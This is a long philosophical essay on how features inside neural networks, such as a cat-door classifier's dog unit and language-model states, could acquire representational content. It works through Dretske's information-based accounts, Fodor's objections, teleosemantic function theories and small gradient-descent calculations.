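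Dretske suggests that structures in the brain acquire their jobs through learning, since nobody assigns those jobs by convention. To teach a child what a bird is, an adult shows the child birds and other things, and gives feedback on the child's answers. The birds vary in colour, shape, posture and activity, and the child's experience of each one carries all of this information. The child has to develop a single internal structure that responds to the fact that something is a bird and drops everything else. Dretske compares this to a computer program that recognises the letter A, which must discard the size, colour and orientation of each A to produce the same internal result for all of them. He says it is a miracle, as far as he is concerned, how children manage this.

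Once the child can reliably tell birds from other animals, the structure has the content that this is a bird, because that is the information it developed to carry. Dretske counts as content only the most specific piece of information that an instance of the structure carries. Later the child sees an airplane and says "bird". The child now has a false belief, because the airplane has triggered an instance of the structure, and this instance represents the airplane as a bird, just as the misplaced ink represents dry land as water.

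This gives an answer to the question about C₁ and C₂. The learning situation is C₁, and the state keeps the meaning it acquired there because each later instance gets its meaning from the type. Gökel (2018), in *The Trouble of Misrepresentation in Dretske’s Information-Theoretic Account*, objects that the theory has already ruled out errors, since information is never false, and that explaining how errors occur can't make them possible. But Dretske distinguishes the information that an instance carries on a given occasion from the information that the structure developed to carry, and the objection seems to conflate them. Only the latter is the structure's content, and a particular instance can fail to carry it. The harder question is whether learning gives a structure a content as definite as "bird".

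Unit 7 looks like a good case for the account. The training program adjusted the weights until the unit responded to dogs and not to cats, and the fox appeared only after training. So the unit means "dog" and misrepresents the fox. Feature B, by contrast, tracked snow perfectly during training and wolves only imperfectly, so it developed to carry information about snow. When it fires for a husky on snow, it correctly represents the snow, though the network may wrongly answer "wolf".

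### When learning ends

Fodor first objects that learning has no clear end. People adjust their use of words all their lives, and he sees no moment at which a learner stops practising with a symbol and starts using it in earnest. Gökel agrees that learning a concept is more plausibly a lifetime activity. If the child is still learning when the airplane appears, the airplane helps shape the structure, and the account gives no reason to call the child's response to it an error.

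The best reply is that a boundary can be vague and still be real, like the one between childhood and adulthood. Dretske says the child's concept may become more refined over time and grow closer to the adult one. Fodor grants that some idealisation might be appropriate, but doubts it could yield a distinction rigorous enough to separate truth from falsehood. This doubt may be less damaging than he thinks. When a two-year-old calls a cow "dog", the parents usually can't say whether she has made a mistake about the cow or has a word that covers most four-legged things, and perhaps there is no fact of the matter yet.

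This vagueness disappears for the network in the cat door, because the training program makes its last change to the weights at a definite time, which an engineer can look up in a log. (Some networks keep changing after release, which complicates this.) But the end of training may still be the wrong time to choose. Engineers stop training when the money runs out or the results stop improving, and they often save copies of the weights during training. A copy from an hour before the end would probably respond to the fox much as the final one does, so it is hard to see why the last hour should matter to what unit 7 means.

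Engineers also pause regularly during training to test the network on a separate set of pictures, which the program doesn't use to compute changes to the weights. Suppose that a week before training ends, one of these pictures shows a fox, and it activates unit 7. Because this happened during the learning period, the unit's response to the fox would count towards what the unit means. Yet the picture had no effect on the unit, except perhaps by influencing when the engineers decided to stop training. The account would be better if it counted only the inputs from which the program computed changes to the weights. For a network these form a definite list, though nobody could draw up such a list for a child.

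### A fox the day before

Fodor considers the missing end point a minor problem. In his main objection, he grants that training ends sharply and that every response during it is to the right thing. Some time later, a fox triggers the state. If a fox can do this after training, one would also have done it during training, had it been present. So if we count what would have happened as well as what did, training established a correlation between the state and dogs or foxes, and the response to the fox is correct. Gökel makes the same point with Dretske's own example. One day before graduation, the pupil looks up at the sky, sees an airplane and takes it for a bird.

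Counting only what actually happened in training wouldn't help Dretske favour "dog" either. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, quotes a later argument of Fodor's that any training is finite, so indefinitely many disjunctive properties fit everything that occurred in it. If the training pictures included no foxes or statues, Unit 7's record fits "dog", "dog or fox" and "dog or garden statue of a dog" equally well. Besides, Dretske defines information by lawful dependence, which concerns what would happen as well as what does. Fodor points out that Dretske accepts the consequences in another case, that of a planet with both water and a different substance that passes for it. According to Dretske, someone there who learns the concept of water from samples of only one of them has a concept that covers both.

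Dretske also relies on a counterfactual to explain why the child's concept of water isn't a concept of oxygen. Every sample of water in the child's lessons contains oxygen atoms, but the child wouldn't respond to rust or air, which also contain oxygen, the way they respond to water. Unit 7 does respond when given the same kind of test with foxes. One could consistently hold that the lack of a response rules out a content without holding that a response establishes one, but we would still need something else to rule out foxes.

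Rønning puts the objection as a dilemma, with a cat on a dark night in place of the fox. If such a cat would have triggered the state during training, the state's content includes it. If it wouldn't have, there is no reason to think that it could do so later, and the state never misrepresents anything. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, also concludes that the appeal to learning fails to show that misrepresentation is possible.

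Fodor's argument fits networks better than it fits the pupils he had in mind. The second half of the dilemma is weak for people, because a pupil who pays attention in class may be tired or distracted a year later and misidentify a cat that she would have recognized in the lesson. A network with fixed weights gives the same activations for the same picture, provided that the hardware works and that engineers run the network in the same way. (Some training methods switch off units at random, which engineers stop doing after training.) So a picture of a fox that activates unit 7 at the door would also have activated it immediately after the last change to the weights. It would almost certainly have activated it just before that change too, since late changes are usually tiny.

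But a fox could have appeared in training in more than one way. A single fox shown near the end would have activated unit 7. Thousands of labelled foxes included from the beginning might have produced a unit that didn't respond to foxes.

A small calculation shows how. Give the network a third score, for "fox", and suppose that only unit 7 feeds the scores, with weights of 1.5 for "dog", −1 for "cat" and 0 for "fox". A picture of a fox activates the unit at 2, so the scores are 3, −2 and 0. The standard way to turn scores into probabilities is to raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total, which gives 0.947 for "dog", 0.006 for "cat" and 0.047 for "fox". If the label is "fox", the loss is −ln 0.047, or about 3.1. Writing a for unit 7's activation, w for the weights, p for the probabilities and y for the label (1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others), the loss changes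 with the activation at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \sum_k w_k (p_k - y_k) = 1.5(0.947) - 1(0.006) + 0(-0.953) \approx 1.41$$

This is positive, so the loss would be lower if unit 7 were less active on this picture, and the program adjusts the weights of earlier layers to reduce that activity. Training on one picture of a fox has very little effect. With a step size of 0.01, changing the three weights that lead from unit 7 to the scores raises the probability of "fox" from 0.047 to 0.051. Training on thousands of fox pictures might remove the response altogether.

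Labelled foxes might also leave unit 7's response to foxes in place, because the program can instead reduce the loss by weakening the connection from unit 7 to "dog" and strengthening the one to "fox". If other units in a larger network learn to tell foxes from dogs, unit 7 can keep responding to both, serving as a detector of dog-like animals. The only sure way to find out is to retrain the network with foxes in the data, and then it may be unclear which unit, if any, corresponds to the old unit 7. So the claim that labelled foxes would have removed the response is plausible for some features and false for others. Where it is true, dogs and foxes differ in a way that Fodor's argument overlooks, since training on dogs sustained the response and training on foxes would have removed it.

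### Who does the correcting

Fodor considered a reply of this kind for human learners. On this reply, the teacher would have corrected the pupil if a fox had triggered the state during training, but would not have corrected the response to a dog. He thinks neither he nor Dretske can accept this. It makes content depend on what the teacher would have approved of, whereas Dretske's basic principle is that content depends on how a state correlates with the world. The teacher's intention to teach "dog" is also itself about something, so neither philosopher can use it to explain how states come to be about things. Gökel makes the same complaint and extends it to the schooling and social conventions in the example.

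In gradient training, a program without intentions corrects the network. The labels are numbers in a file, and one can explain how they change the weights without mentioning what anybody meant by them. People wrote the labels, but in that explanation their writing them is only one more cause of the final weights.

That works for the pictures in the file, but none of them show foxes. To work out what foxes would have done to unit 7, we have to suppose that somebody labelled them, and the result depends on the label. The makers of the cat door had only two labels, and they might well have put foxes under "dog", since they only wanted to keep out animals that aren't cats. With only those two scores, the network in the calculation gives "dog" a probability of 0.993, and the rate of change of the loss with respect to unit 7's activity is about −0.017. The loss would then have been slightly lower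 if unit 7 had been more active, so foxes would have strengthened the response. Makers who wanted finer distinctions would have added a third label, and foxes would then have weakened the response. The label depends on what the makers wanted, so the reply has to rely on the teacher's intentions to settle what foxes would have done.

Someone who studies networks but isn't trying to explain where minds come from may be happy to rely on the makers' intentions. Fodor allows that some things, including tree rings, represent only because of an observer's interests. Relying on the makers' intentions is reasonable for the final score for "dog", but it helps less with unit 7, because the makers never intended anything about that unit and may not know it exists.

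### Learning from text without a labeller

Language models learn most of what they know without labels. The training program cuts a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is

$$L = -\ln p(\text{the token that actually comes next})$$

If the next word is "dog" and the network gave it a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.2. With a probability of 0.02, the loss would be 3.9. The program then adjusts the weights by gradient descent as before. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text already contains the next token.

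Suppose that a feature in such a model becomes active when a passage is about a dog, and that the training text never mentioned foxes. After training, a user's story about a fox activates the feature. If the training text had included foxes, treating them like dogs would have made some predictions worse, because passages about foxes tend to continue differently, with more mentions of hen houses and fewer of leads. Separating the two would therefore have lowered the loss. To conclude this, we need to suppose what the extra text would have contained, but not how a labeller would have classified it.

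Next-token prediction seems to avoid the objection about the teacher, though not completely. Few of the writers intended to teach a network anything, but the people who assembled the text did intend to, and "if the text had mentioned foxes" covers many different collections they could have assembled. A model that learned to predict a weather station's next reading would be a cleaner case, since no author's intentions would affect the readings.

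Fodor's other complaint still applies. If the feature means "dog" because training would have penalised its response to foxes, its content no longer depends on correlation alone. That makes this a different theory from the one Dretske began with, though possibly a better one.

Doing without a teacher also changes what the network learns. An adult who corrects a child cares whether the thing in front of them is a bird, whereas the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the next token. If a writer mistakes a fox for a dog and writes "dog", a network that predicted "fox" incurs a larger loss than one that predicted "dog". Training therefore favours features that help to predict what people write, including mistakes, jokes and fiction. These features may still carry much information about animals, because what people write about dogs depends in part on what dogs are like. But if content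 is the information that a structure developed to carry, one can at least argue that a dog feature is about a topic in the text, and that it is right whenever the text is about dogs, even imaginary ones.

### Mistakes made while learning

If a state's content is whatever it carries information about during learning, the state can't be wrong during that time. *Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6*, a set of lecture notes on theories of meaning, objects that learners make most of their mistakes early on and that learning is supposed to reduce them. The notes suggest, without quite endorsing, the reply that early mistakes may be errors of behaviour, where the learner does something bad for it. On this reply, early mistakes need not involve an internal state that already means "mouse" and occurs in response to a shrew.

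The reply is more convincing for networks. A network with random weights will mislabel roughly half the pictures in a set with equal numbers of cats and dogs. We can count these errors by comparing its answers with the labels, but we aren't tempted to say that unit 7 already represented dogs and misrepresented a cat as one.

The problem arises late in training, when unit 7 has nearly reached its final form. Suppose a picture of an unusual cat activates it just before the last change to the weights. On this account, the activation can't count as an error, although the same response a moment later would. It would be natural to apply the finished unit's content retrospectively and say that the unit was already making a mistake. Content would then depend on how the finished unit responds to the training pictures, rather than on how it responded to them during training, when its weights were different.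 This version is probably preferable for networks, because anyone with the final weights and the training data can check it. It also makes most of the actual learning history irrelevant to the unit's content.

The strict account also requires learning to produce a perfect indicator. The chapter on Dretske that follows *Covariance II* objects that organisms seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If we stipulate that learning takes place only where a perfect indicator develops, there may be no learning at all. The same chapter reads the learning period as a form of idealisation. On this reading, a state's content is the information it would carry in ideal conditions, and Dretske adds, implausibly, that conditions during learning really are ideal.

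In a passage that Fodor quotes, Dretske says that teachers take special care to make the signals in the learning situation strong enough to deliver the required information. Engineers, by contrast, often crop, blur and darken their training pictures so that the network can handle bad ones later, and a badly blurred dog may look no different from a blurred cat. Even with clear pictures, features are rarely perfect. Feature A in the wolf example sometimes fired for huskies in training, so on the strict account it never came to mean "wolf".

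*Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6* raises the possibility that a state means "mouse" because mice cause it most of the time and shrews only occasionally. Applied to the training data, this gives feature A the content "wolf" and counts one firing in twenty as an error. A still means "wolf" in use, where most of its firings are on huskies, because only the proportions in training count. This is a clear improvement on the strict account, and it agrees with what most people would say about feature A. But it also makes content depend on the mix of pictures that somebody chose to collect. Given its firing rates, A responds to more wolves than huskies only if wolves make up over 5% of the pictures. With 1% wolves in the training set, the same feature would have responded mostly to huskies, although training on such a set might well have produced a different feature.

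### States that nobody taught

The account also seems to leave out every state that the subject didn't learn. Fodor objects that it leaves no way for innate information to be false. Dretske mentions concepts that we might be born with, and a defender could say that evolution gave these their content, much as a teacher gives learned concepts theirs. The lecture notes raise the possibility that the restriction to learned states is a strength of the theory. It might be, if one thinks that a structure never adjusted in light of its results is just a part that reacts to things.

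Most networks start with random weights, so they have few innate features. But an engineer can also set weights by hand, as with the small edge detector whose weights are 1 and −1. Training could have produced the same weights, and the two versions would respond identically to every input. On the learning account, only the trained version has the kind of content that the child's structure has. The hand-set version gets its content, if it has any, from the engineer, as blue ink gets its meaning from mapmakers. If this account is right, the weights alone don't determine a feature's content.

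Copies raise a similar but easier question. The network in the cat door is presumably a copy of a file from another machine, so strictly speaking it never learned anything. Dretske's map suggests that the copy's features still have the same content as the original's, just as a reprinted map means the same as the original without a new survey of the land.

Chance correlations pose a further problem. Among the thousands of units in an untrained network, one may happen to respond more strongly to dogs than to cats. If later layers come to rely on it, training may hardly change the weights that feed into it. It would then be misleading to say that the unit developed during training to carry information about dogs, because it carried about as much before training began. Training kept the unit and connected it to the right answers, and explaining its content that way is closer to Dretske's revised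 theory of 1988.

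## Content from what training selected a feature to do

Training might take a unit that already responds to dogs by chance and connect it to the score for "dog". Another unit might respond to dogs just as well without ever affecting a score. Both units correlate with dogs during training, so correlation alone doesn't distinguish them. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske asks which of a state's correlations explains why learning gave the state its job.

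### Recruited for what it indicates

*Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6* illustrates Dretske's 1988 theory with Buster, an imaginary animal living among stinging creatures called furms. A state C already occurs in Buster's brain when a furm is near. After a few stings his brain changes, and from then on C makes him run away. On this account, learning recruited C to make him flee because C indicated furms, and that is why C now means that a furm is there. A state that correlated with furms but never came to control anything would not have this content.

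When Buster next meets a furm and runs, his running has two kinds of cause. The triggering cause is the occurrence of C, which sets his legs moving. The structuring cause is his earlier encounters with furms, which gave C this effect. In the cat door, unit 7's activation is the triggering cause of the bolt staying shut. An engineer could follow the numbers from the camera to the bolt without mentioning dogs, but to explain why unit 7 has a strong connection to "dog", they would have to mention the training pictures and what they showed.

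Dretske also uses this distinction to explain how content can affect behavior. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings has no effect on the glass. The content of a belief might also have no effect, since the electrical properties of C would move Buster's legs whatever C was about. Structuring causes give content a causal role, because the fact that C indicated furms is part of why C moves his legs. On this account content depends on history, so an exact duplicate of Buster with no past would have no such content.

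The theory also rules out some irrelevant correlations. The magnets in magnetic bacteria point towards water with little oxygen, and they may also point in some person's favorite direction. Only the correlation with oxygen helps to explain why the bacteria have magnets.

### Furms and murms

The philosopher Robert Cummins objected that the recruited state may never have indicated its supposed target. In the notes' simplified version, harmless models of furms, called murms, also cause C. C therefore already indicated furms-or-murms, rather than furms, when Buster's learning recruited it, and the disjunction problem returns.

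Dretske explains C's recruitment by what C indicated, and on his strict definition C did not indicate furms. So he cannot simply give the natural answer, that C was recruited because of its connection with furms, the only things that sting. According to the notes, the only solution Cummins sees is to appeal to what C would covary with in ideal conditions, and this turns out to be circular.

At least two other responses seem possible. One is to drop indication and explain content by function alone, as Millikan does. The other is to weaken indication along Scarantino's lines, so that C only has to make a furm more probable. C did that, and it was enough to make running away worthwhile, since an animal that flees from ten furms and two murms is still much better off than one that stays and gets stung. Dretske would have to give up his requirement of certainty, but recruitment never seems to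 have needed it.

The weaker version also avoids a problem with taking a feature's most common cause as its content. Suppose that only 1% of a training set showed wolves, so that five out of six of feature A's firings were on huskies. Training would still connect A to the score for "wolf", provided that no other feature already supplied the same information. A network that used only the proportions of the labels would have an average loss of 0.081 bits, which is the uncertainty at the source. A network that also used A could reduce the loss to the equivocation, 0.044 bits. The reduction is exactly the information that A transmits about the label. A's correlation with wolves would therefore explain why training kept its connection, and A would represent wolves even though most of its firings were errors.

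The 1981 and 1988 theories disagree about feature B, which fires exactly when there is snow. Under the 1981 theory, B represents snow. But training connected B to "wolf" because a wolf was present 95% of the time B fired. If snow had been equally common behind both animals, that connection would have stayed near zero. So under the weakened 1988 theory, there is a good case that B represents wolves and misrepresents a husky on snow as a wolf.

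### What success depended on

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) develops this kind of explanation for simple processes, like those that adjust your steps on a busy street, and sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states. His account therefore fits features better than Dretske's, which was designed for beliefs.

Shea starts with what the whole system does. A system has a "task function" when it robustly produces an outcome across a range of inputs and circumstances, and some process has stabilised this behaviour. Shea recognises three such processes: natural selection, contribution to an organism's own persistence, and learning with feedback, where the system produces an outcome now because producing it earlier led to good feedback. Shea then looks inside the system for correlations that explain how it achieves the outcome. A state represents the condition whose correlation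 with it plays an "unmediated" role in that explanation.

This requirement excludes some of the intermediate causes that were a problem for simpler theories. Unit 7 correlates with a pattern of pixels as well as with dogs. Its correlation with the pattern helps to explain the network's correct answers only because the pattern correlates with dogs, so its explanatory role is mediated. The correlation with dogs explains success directly if success means identifying the animal correctly, but only through the labels if success means matching the label in the file. This difference hardly matters for the cat door, where labels and animals agreed throughout training, but it matters a great deal for language models.

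Functions allow for error in a way that information does not. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, point out that a trait's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present structure. A heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping. Likewise, unit 7 could have the function of firing for dogs and still fire for a fox.

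### One step of training

In all these accounts, functions come from a process that keeps some things and not others. To see what gradient descent keeps, suppose that two units feed a single score for "dog". Unit 7 is active for dogs and unit 9 is active for grass. Each connects to the score with weight 0.2, and the network converts the score z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The batch has four pictures, each labelled 1 for a dog or 0 for a cat. The error is the probability minus the label.

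| Picture | Unit 7 | Unit 9 | Label | Probability of "dog" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Dog indoors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Cat on grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Cat indoors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For each connection, the program multiplies the unit's activation by the error on each picture, averages the results, and moves the weight the other way:

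$$\Delta w_i = -\eta \times \text{average of } (p - y)\,a_i$$

The average is (−0.40 − 0.45)/4, or about −0.21, for unit 7 and (−0.40 + 0.55)/4, or about 0.04, for unit 9. With a step size η of 1, which is large but keeps the arithmetic simple, unit 7's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.41 and unit 9's falls to 0.16.

A connection therefore grows if its unit tends to be active on pictures where the score was too low. The formula refers only to activations and labels, but dogs are still part of the explanation. Unit 7's activity correlated with the labels because there were dogs in the pictures and somebody had labelled them correctly, and that correlation explains the rise to 0.41.

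The program also adjusts the weights that lead into unit 7, in proportion to

$$(p - y) \times w_7 \times (\text{the value arriving through that weight})$$

This strengthens whatever made the unit active for dogs, so training improves the detector as well as connecting it to the output. Because the adjustment is multiplied by w₇, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero gets no such adjustment. This is quite close to Dretske's idea, in that a state has to affect the output before learning can shape that state.

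### Whether this is selection

Teleosemantics is the view that content comes from biological functions, and functions from selection. Novelty is an obvious difficulty for this view, because natural selection cannot have given anyone a state for representing microwave ovens. Garson and Papineau reply that selection also happens within a lifetime. In their example, a rat enters a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red, another to blue, and both connect to a third that makes the rat eat. Eating red things brings food, so the brain keeps the connection from the "red" neuron and loses the other. The surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding, because that effect is why the brain kept it.

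Some defenders of teleosemantics take the rat's state to represent that something edible is present, since feeding succeeds only if it is. Karen Neander, another defender, looks at what the state has the function of responding to and says that it represents red things. Her approach would presumably make feature B a snow detector again.

The philosopher Justine Kingsbury argues that keeping some things and losing others, which she calls sorting, is not enough to confer functions. She allows that learning from rewards may count as selection, since a rewarded action leads to more actions of the same kind. But the surviving connection in the rat's brain doesn't multiply in this way. As Garson and Papineau report her argument, selection requires things that reproduce, with some variants leaving more descendants than others. If someone considers two hypotheses and discards one, the other has merely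 survived. Similarly, hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but hardness is not their function.

By this standard gradient descent doesn't confer functions. The network usually has the same connections at the end of training as at the beginning, with different values, and no connection makes copies of itself. (Some programs do copy and mutate whole networks and keep the best ones, but these are not the usual way of training large models.)

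Garson's theory of functions drops the requirement of reproduction. A trait's function is an effect that, in the past, helped it reproduce more or persist better than its rivals. Garson and Papineau regard it as arbitrary to limit functions to things that reproduce. They exclude rocks from having functions because the members of a population have to affect one another's chances, whereas a rock erodes at the same rate whatever happens to other rocks.

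The strength of one connection in a network can affect how much another gains in training. Suppose the network also had a unit 12, which responds exactly as unit 7 does but whose connection to the score starts at 0. In the step above, it would gain the same 0.21 as unit 7. But if unit 7's weight had already been 3, the network would have given the two dogs probabilities of 0.96 and 0.95, and with so little error left to correct, unit 12 would have gained only 0.02. Many training programs also shrink every weight a little at each step. If the reduction is 1%, a connection that error correction doesn't strengthen loses more than 99% of its value in 500 steps. In how their connections compete, at least, networks seem much more like synapses than rocks.

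Garson and Papineau also note that natural selection is often cumulative, with the results of one round entering the next, and that nothing like this happens to the rocks. They aren't sure that functions require cumulative selection. The dark form of the peppered moth went from a small fraction of Manchester's moths in the 1840s to over 90% by the 1890s. This may have been a simple change in numbers, yet many people would say that the dark wings have the function of camouflage. Gradient descent would meet the requirement anyway, because each step begins with the weights that earlier steps produced, and later layers learn to use features that earlier layers have acquired.

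A more serious difference is that natural selection depends on effects that variants actually had. The rat ate the red things. But the program never tries a weight of 0.41 before adopting it. It calculates, from what the network did with a weight of 0.2, that a larger one would have lowered the loss. A strict reader of Garson's definition could object that the new weight has not yet had any effects. This objection becomes much weaker as training goes on, because the program keeps recalculating. If unit 7's connection started to raise the loss on later batches, the program would reduce its weight, so the connection survives largely because of what it does. The difference probably matters even less for Shea's account, since he requires that feedback on past performance explain present performance.

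Even if Kingsbury is right, a network's units might still derive functions from the program that trains them. Garson and Papineau accept that some learning involves no selection for effects. When a dog learns that a bell precedes food, neurons that fire together become connected whether or not the connection is useful. They attribute to such connections what Millikan calls derived functions. A chameleon's skin has the function of hiding the animal against its present background, even if none of its ancestors ever met a background of that color, because evolution built a mechanism for matching backgrounds. Similarly, the dog's new connections derive their functions from a capacity to form associations, which evolution built. A training program is also a mechanism built to produce something useful, but engineers built it, so any functions that units derive from it would depend on the engineers'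 purposes.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, accepts that functions depend on people's purposes but not that they depend on history. It proposes that a system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a component's function is to do whatever contributes to that. The makers don't need to know about the component. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The abstract holds that forming these structures was the minerals' function, even though the Romans didn't know about it. This would answer the complaint that nobody ever intended anything about unit 7.

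Its main argument against relying on history is that researchers look inside networks to explain and predict how they perform in their current use. For the cat door, the two approaches may well assign unit 7 different contents. Training kept unit 7 because it correlated with dogs. The door's owner wants to keep out every animal that isn't a cat, and firing for a fox helps do that, so judged by current use it may not be an error.

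### Functions acquired from text

In a language model's training, the error for each token is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if that token came next. This error is the only feedback that training uses. A feature that correlates with dogs therefore survives because it improves predictions about text, and by Shea's test its correlation with dogs seems to play only a mediated role.

A feature's distance from the world doesn't by itself prevent it from representing things in the world. Rosa Cao argues that a single neuron can represent little beyond its immediate surroundings, such as the quantity of neurotransmitter reaching it. Garson and Papineau reply that a rat's feeding succeeds only if there is food, however many neurons lie in between, so an early neuron in the chain can represent food. Applied to a language model, the same reasoning counts against features representing things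 in the world, because the whole chain succeeds if it predicts the right token.

Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, reaches a textual conclusion of this kind. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word inside a network. A common way to learn embeddings gives each word a list v and gives each neighbouring word a second list u. When "leash" occurs near "dog" in the text, the program makes the change

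$$v_{\text{dog}} \leftarrow v_{\text{dog}} + \eta\,(1 - p)\,u_{\text{leash}}$$

where p is the probability that the current numbers give to the two words occurring together. For pairs that it has put together at random, the program moves v the other way. The numbers for "dog" end up as they are because of the company the word keeps, and a dog that nobody wrote about has no effect on them.

Mallory applies a version of teleosemantics that, like Garson and Papineau's, looks at what the users of a representation need, and concludes that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. Embeddings are also what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe how things are and direct what to do about it. Changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they represent. In the algorithm above, for example, moving the numbers for "dog" towards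 those for "leash" would represent the two words as occurring together more often. Mallory draws this conclusion about one algorithm and treats the contents of an embedding's features separately. The conclusion fits best where the training signal is only which words occur near each other. Language models may get more than that from later stages of training.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states of language models are about the world. The published version (2026) requires that a state stand in suitable causal and informational relations to what it represents, and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information.

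Coelho Mollo and Millière think text can satisfy the condition on information, because people wrote it in response to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, and their thoughts about it depend on what others have said or written. A language model is one step further removed, since it learns from what those people wrote. The 2023 paper also describes experiments in which researchers gave GPT-3, an early large language model, colour words paired with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue, and then asked it for the codes of other colours. It did well, which suggests that it had learned from text how colours relate to one another. They don't treat such a match in structure as sufficient for content, because one can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things.

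Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, and in particular on reinforcement learning from human feedback, to meet the condition on history. In this method, people rank several of a model's answers to each question by stated standards, which usually include truthfulness. Engineers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well on those predictions. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this gives the language model the function of producing factually correct statements as well as predicting tokens. States that help it give true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry information about the world.

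This assumes that the rankings depend on whether the answers are true. But the program only has the predicted rankings. If the raters believed that foxes were a kind of cat, fine-tuning would favour states that led the model to say so. These states may therefore have the function of tracking what raters will accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that when raters check their facts, an answer's truth partly explains its high rank. This reply seems good for questions that raters check, but much weaker where they reward whatever sounds right.

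The objection would also apply beyond language models. The cat door's program had only labels, so by the same reasoning unit 7 would represent whatever labellers call a dog. Anyone who finds that implausible should probably accept that careful raters can connect a language model's states to facts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, gets functions that involve the world from that training. It is hard to see why matching a picture with a caption should differ so much from matching it with the label "dog". Perhaps the difference is that somebody asked the labellers to identify the animal correctly, whereas people write captions for all sorts of reasons. If so, the labellers' instructions matter as well as the training signal.

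A physical signal would avoid this dependence on what people judge to be true, but a robot body isn't enough to supply one. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but nobody trains the model on whether the robot succeeds. In a later summary of their view, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of movement. They argue that some internal states in these newer systems persist because they help the system choose actions that bring about the right result. This is closer to the rat's case than training on text alone, at least where the training signal depends on what the actions achieve.

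Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers have found that it develops internal states that track the board, and that networks of this kind use such states to choose their outputs. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that learning the rules is the most efficient way to predict the next move, so the function of predicting tokens gives rise to the function of predicting legal moves, which concerns pieces and squares. This assumes that training kept these states because they track the board. But the earlier moves determine the board, so in every record of a legal game, a state that tracks a black piece on a certain square also tracks a complicated fact about the preceding text.

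## When several properties coincide in the training data

When two properties always occur together in the training data, as in the Othello records, a feature that correlates with one correlates equally well with the other. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that the training data fix a feature's content. Dretske met the same problem in 1986, when he chose magnetic bacteria as a simple natural case of misrepresentation.

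### Where the magnets point

A bacterium in the northern hemisphere that swims towards magnetic north also swims towards less oxygen. If someone carries it to the southern hemisphere, swimming north takes it up and away from the oxygen-poor sediment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes separating the two with a bar magnet, held nearby to lead the bacterium upwards.

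Dretske wanted an example of "nature's way of making a mistake". Whether the bacterium beside the bar magnet is one depends on what its internal magnets have the function of indicating, and there are at least three candidates.

| What the magnets might represent | At home | Beside the bar magnet | In the southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less oxygen this way | True | False | False |
| The earth's magnetic north this way | True | False | True |
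| Local magnetic north this way | True | True | True |

All three descriptions are true in the bacteria's home waters, where selection took place. Dretske's theory could rule out somebody's favourite direction, which doesn't help to explain why the bacteria have magnets, but magnetic north does help to explain it. The bacteria reach the sediment by following the field, so if evolution selected the magnets for pointing towards less oxygen, it also selected them for pointing north. Dretske concluded that, on his theory as it stood, this was not a clear case of error.

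Dretske then added a requirement about learning. Suppose the bacterium could also find the sediment by sensing dim light. Its inner state would still correlate with a short list of nearby signs (magnetic north or dim light), and that list could be its content. A creature that can keep learning new signs of the same thing has no fixed list, so Dretske thought its state must represent the thing itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers dispute whether this works, and Dretske seems to have dropped it as a general requirement by 1988. The requirement wouldn't help with a network whose weights are fixed. Unit 7 may respond to many signs of a dog, but it can't learn new ones after training ends.

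Researchers who study neural networks face this problem in practice. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, points out that they and philosophers began with similar ideas, such as that A represents B when they have high mutual information. But if properties X and Y agree on every training input, mutual information can't distinguish them, because every feature has exactly as much of it with X as with Y on those inputs. A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a network's activations, can't distinguish them either, because the training labels for X and Y would be identical. More data of the same kind wouldn't help.

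Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* separates two sources of indeterminacy, using the example of dragonfly neurons that fire when a small target moves across the dragonfly's view. The first is the chain of causes, since the neurons correlate both with a mosquito and with the pattern of light it casts on the eye. The second is that a mosquito has many properties, such as being small and being nutritious, and several of them help to explain why evolution kept the neurons. Snow behind a wolf fits neither description, because it is a separate thing that happens to be in the same picture, not a step between the wolf and the network or a property of the wolf. Datasets contain many such coincidences because pictures of objects also include their backgrounds.

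### Water, rust and air

In Dretske's example of a child learning what water is, being water and containing oxygen coincide more strictly than wolves and snow do, because it is a law that water contains oxygen. Any signal that carries the information that something is water therefore also carries the information that it contains oxygen. Dretske's notion of information can't separate these two properties, though it can separate properties that merely happen to go together.

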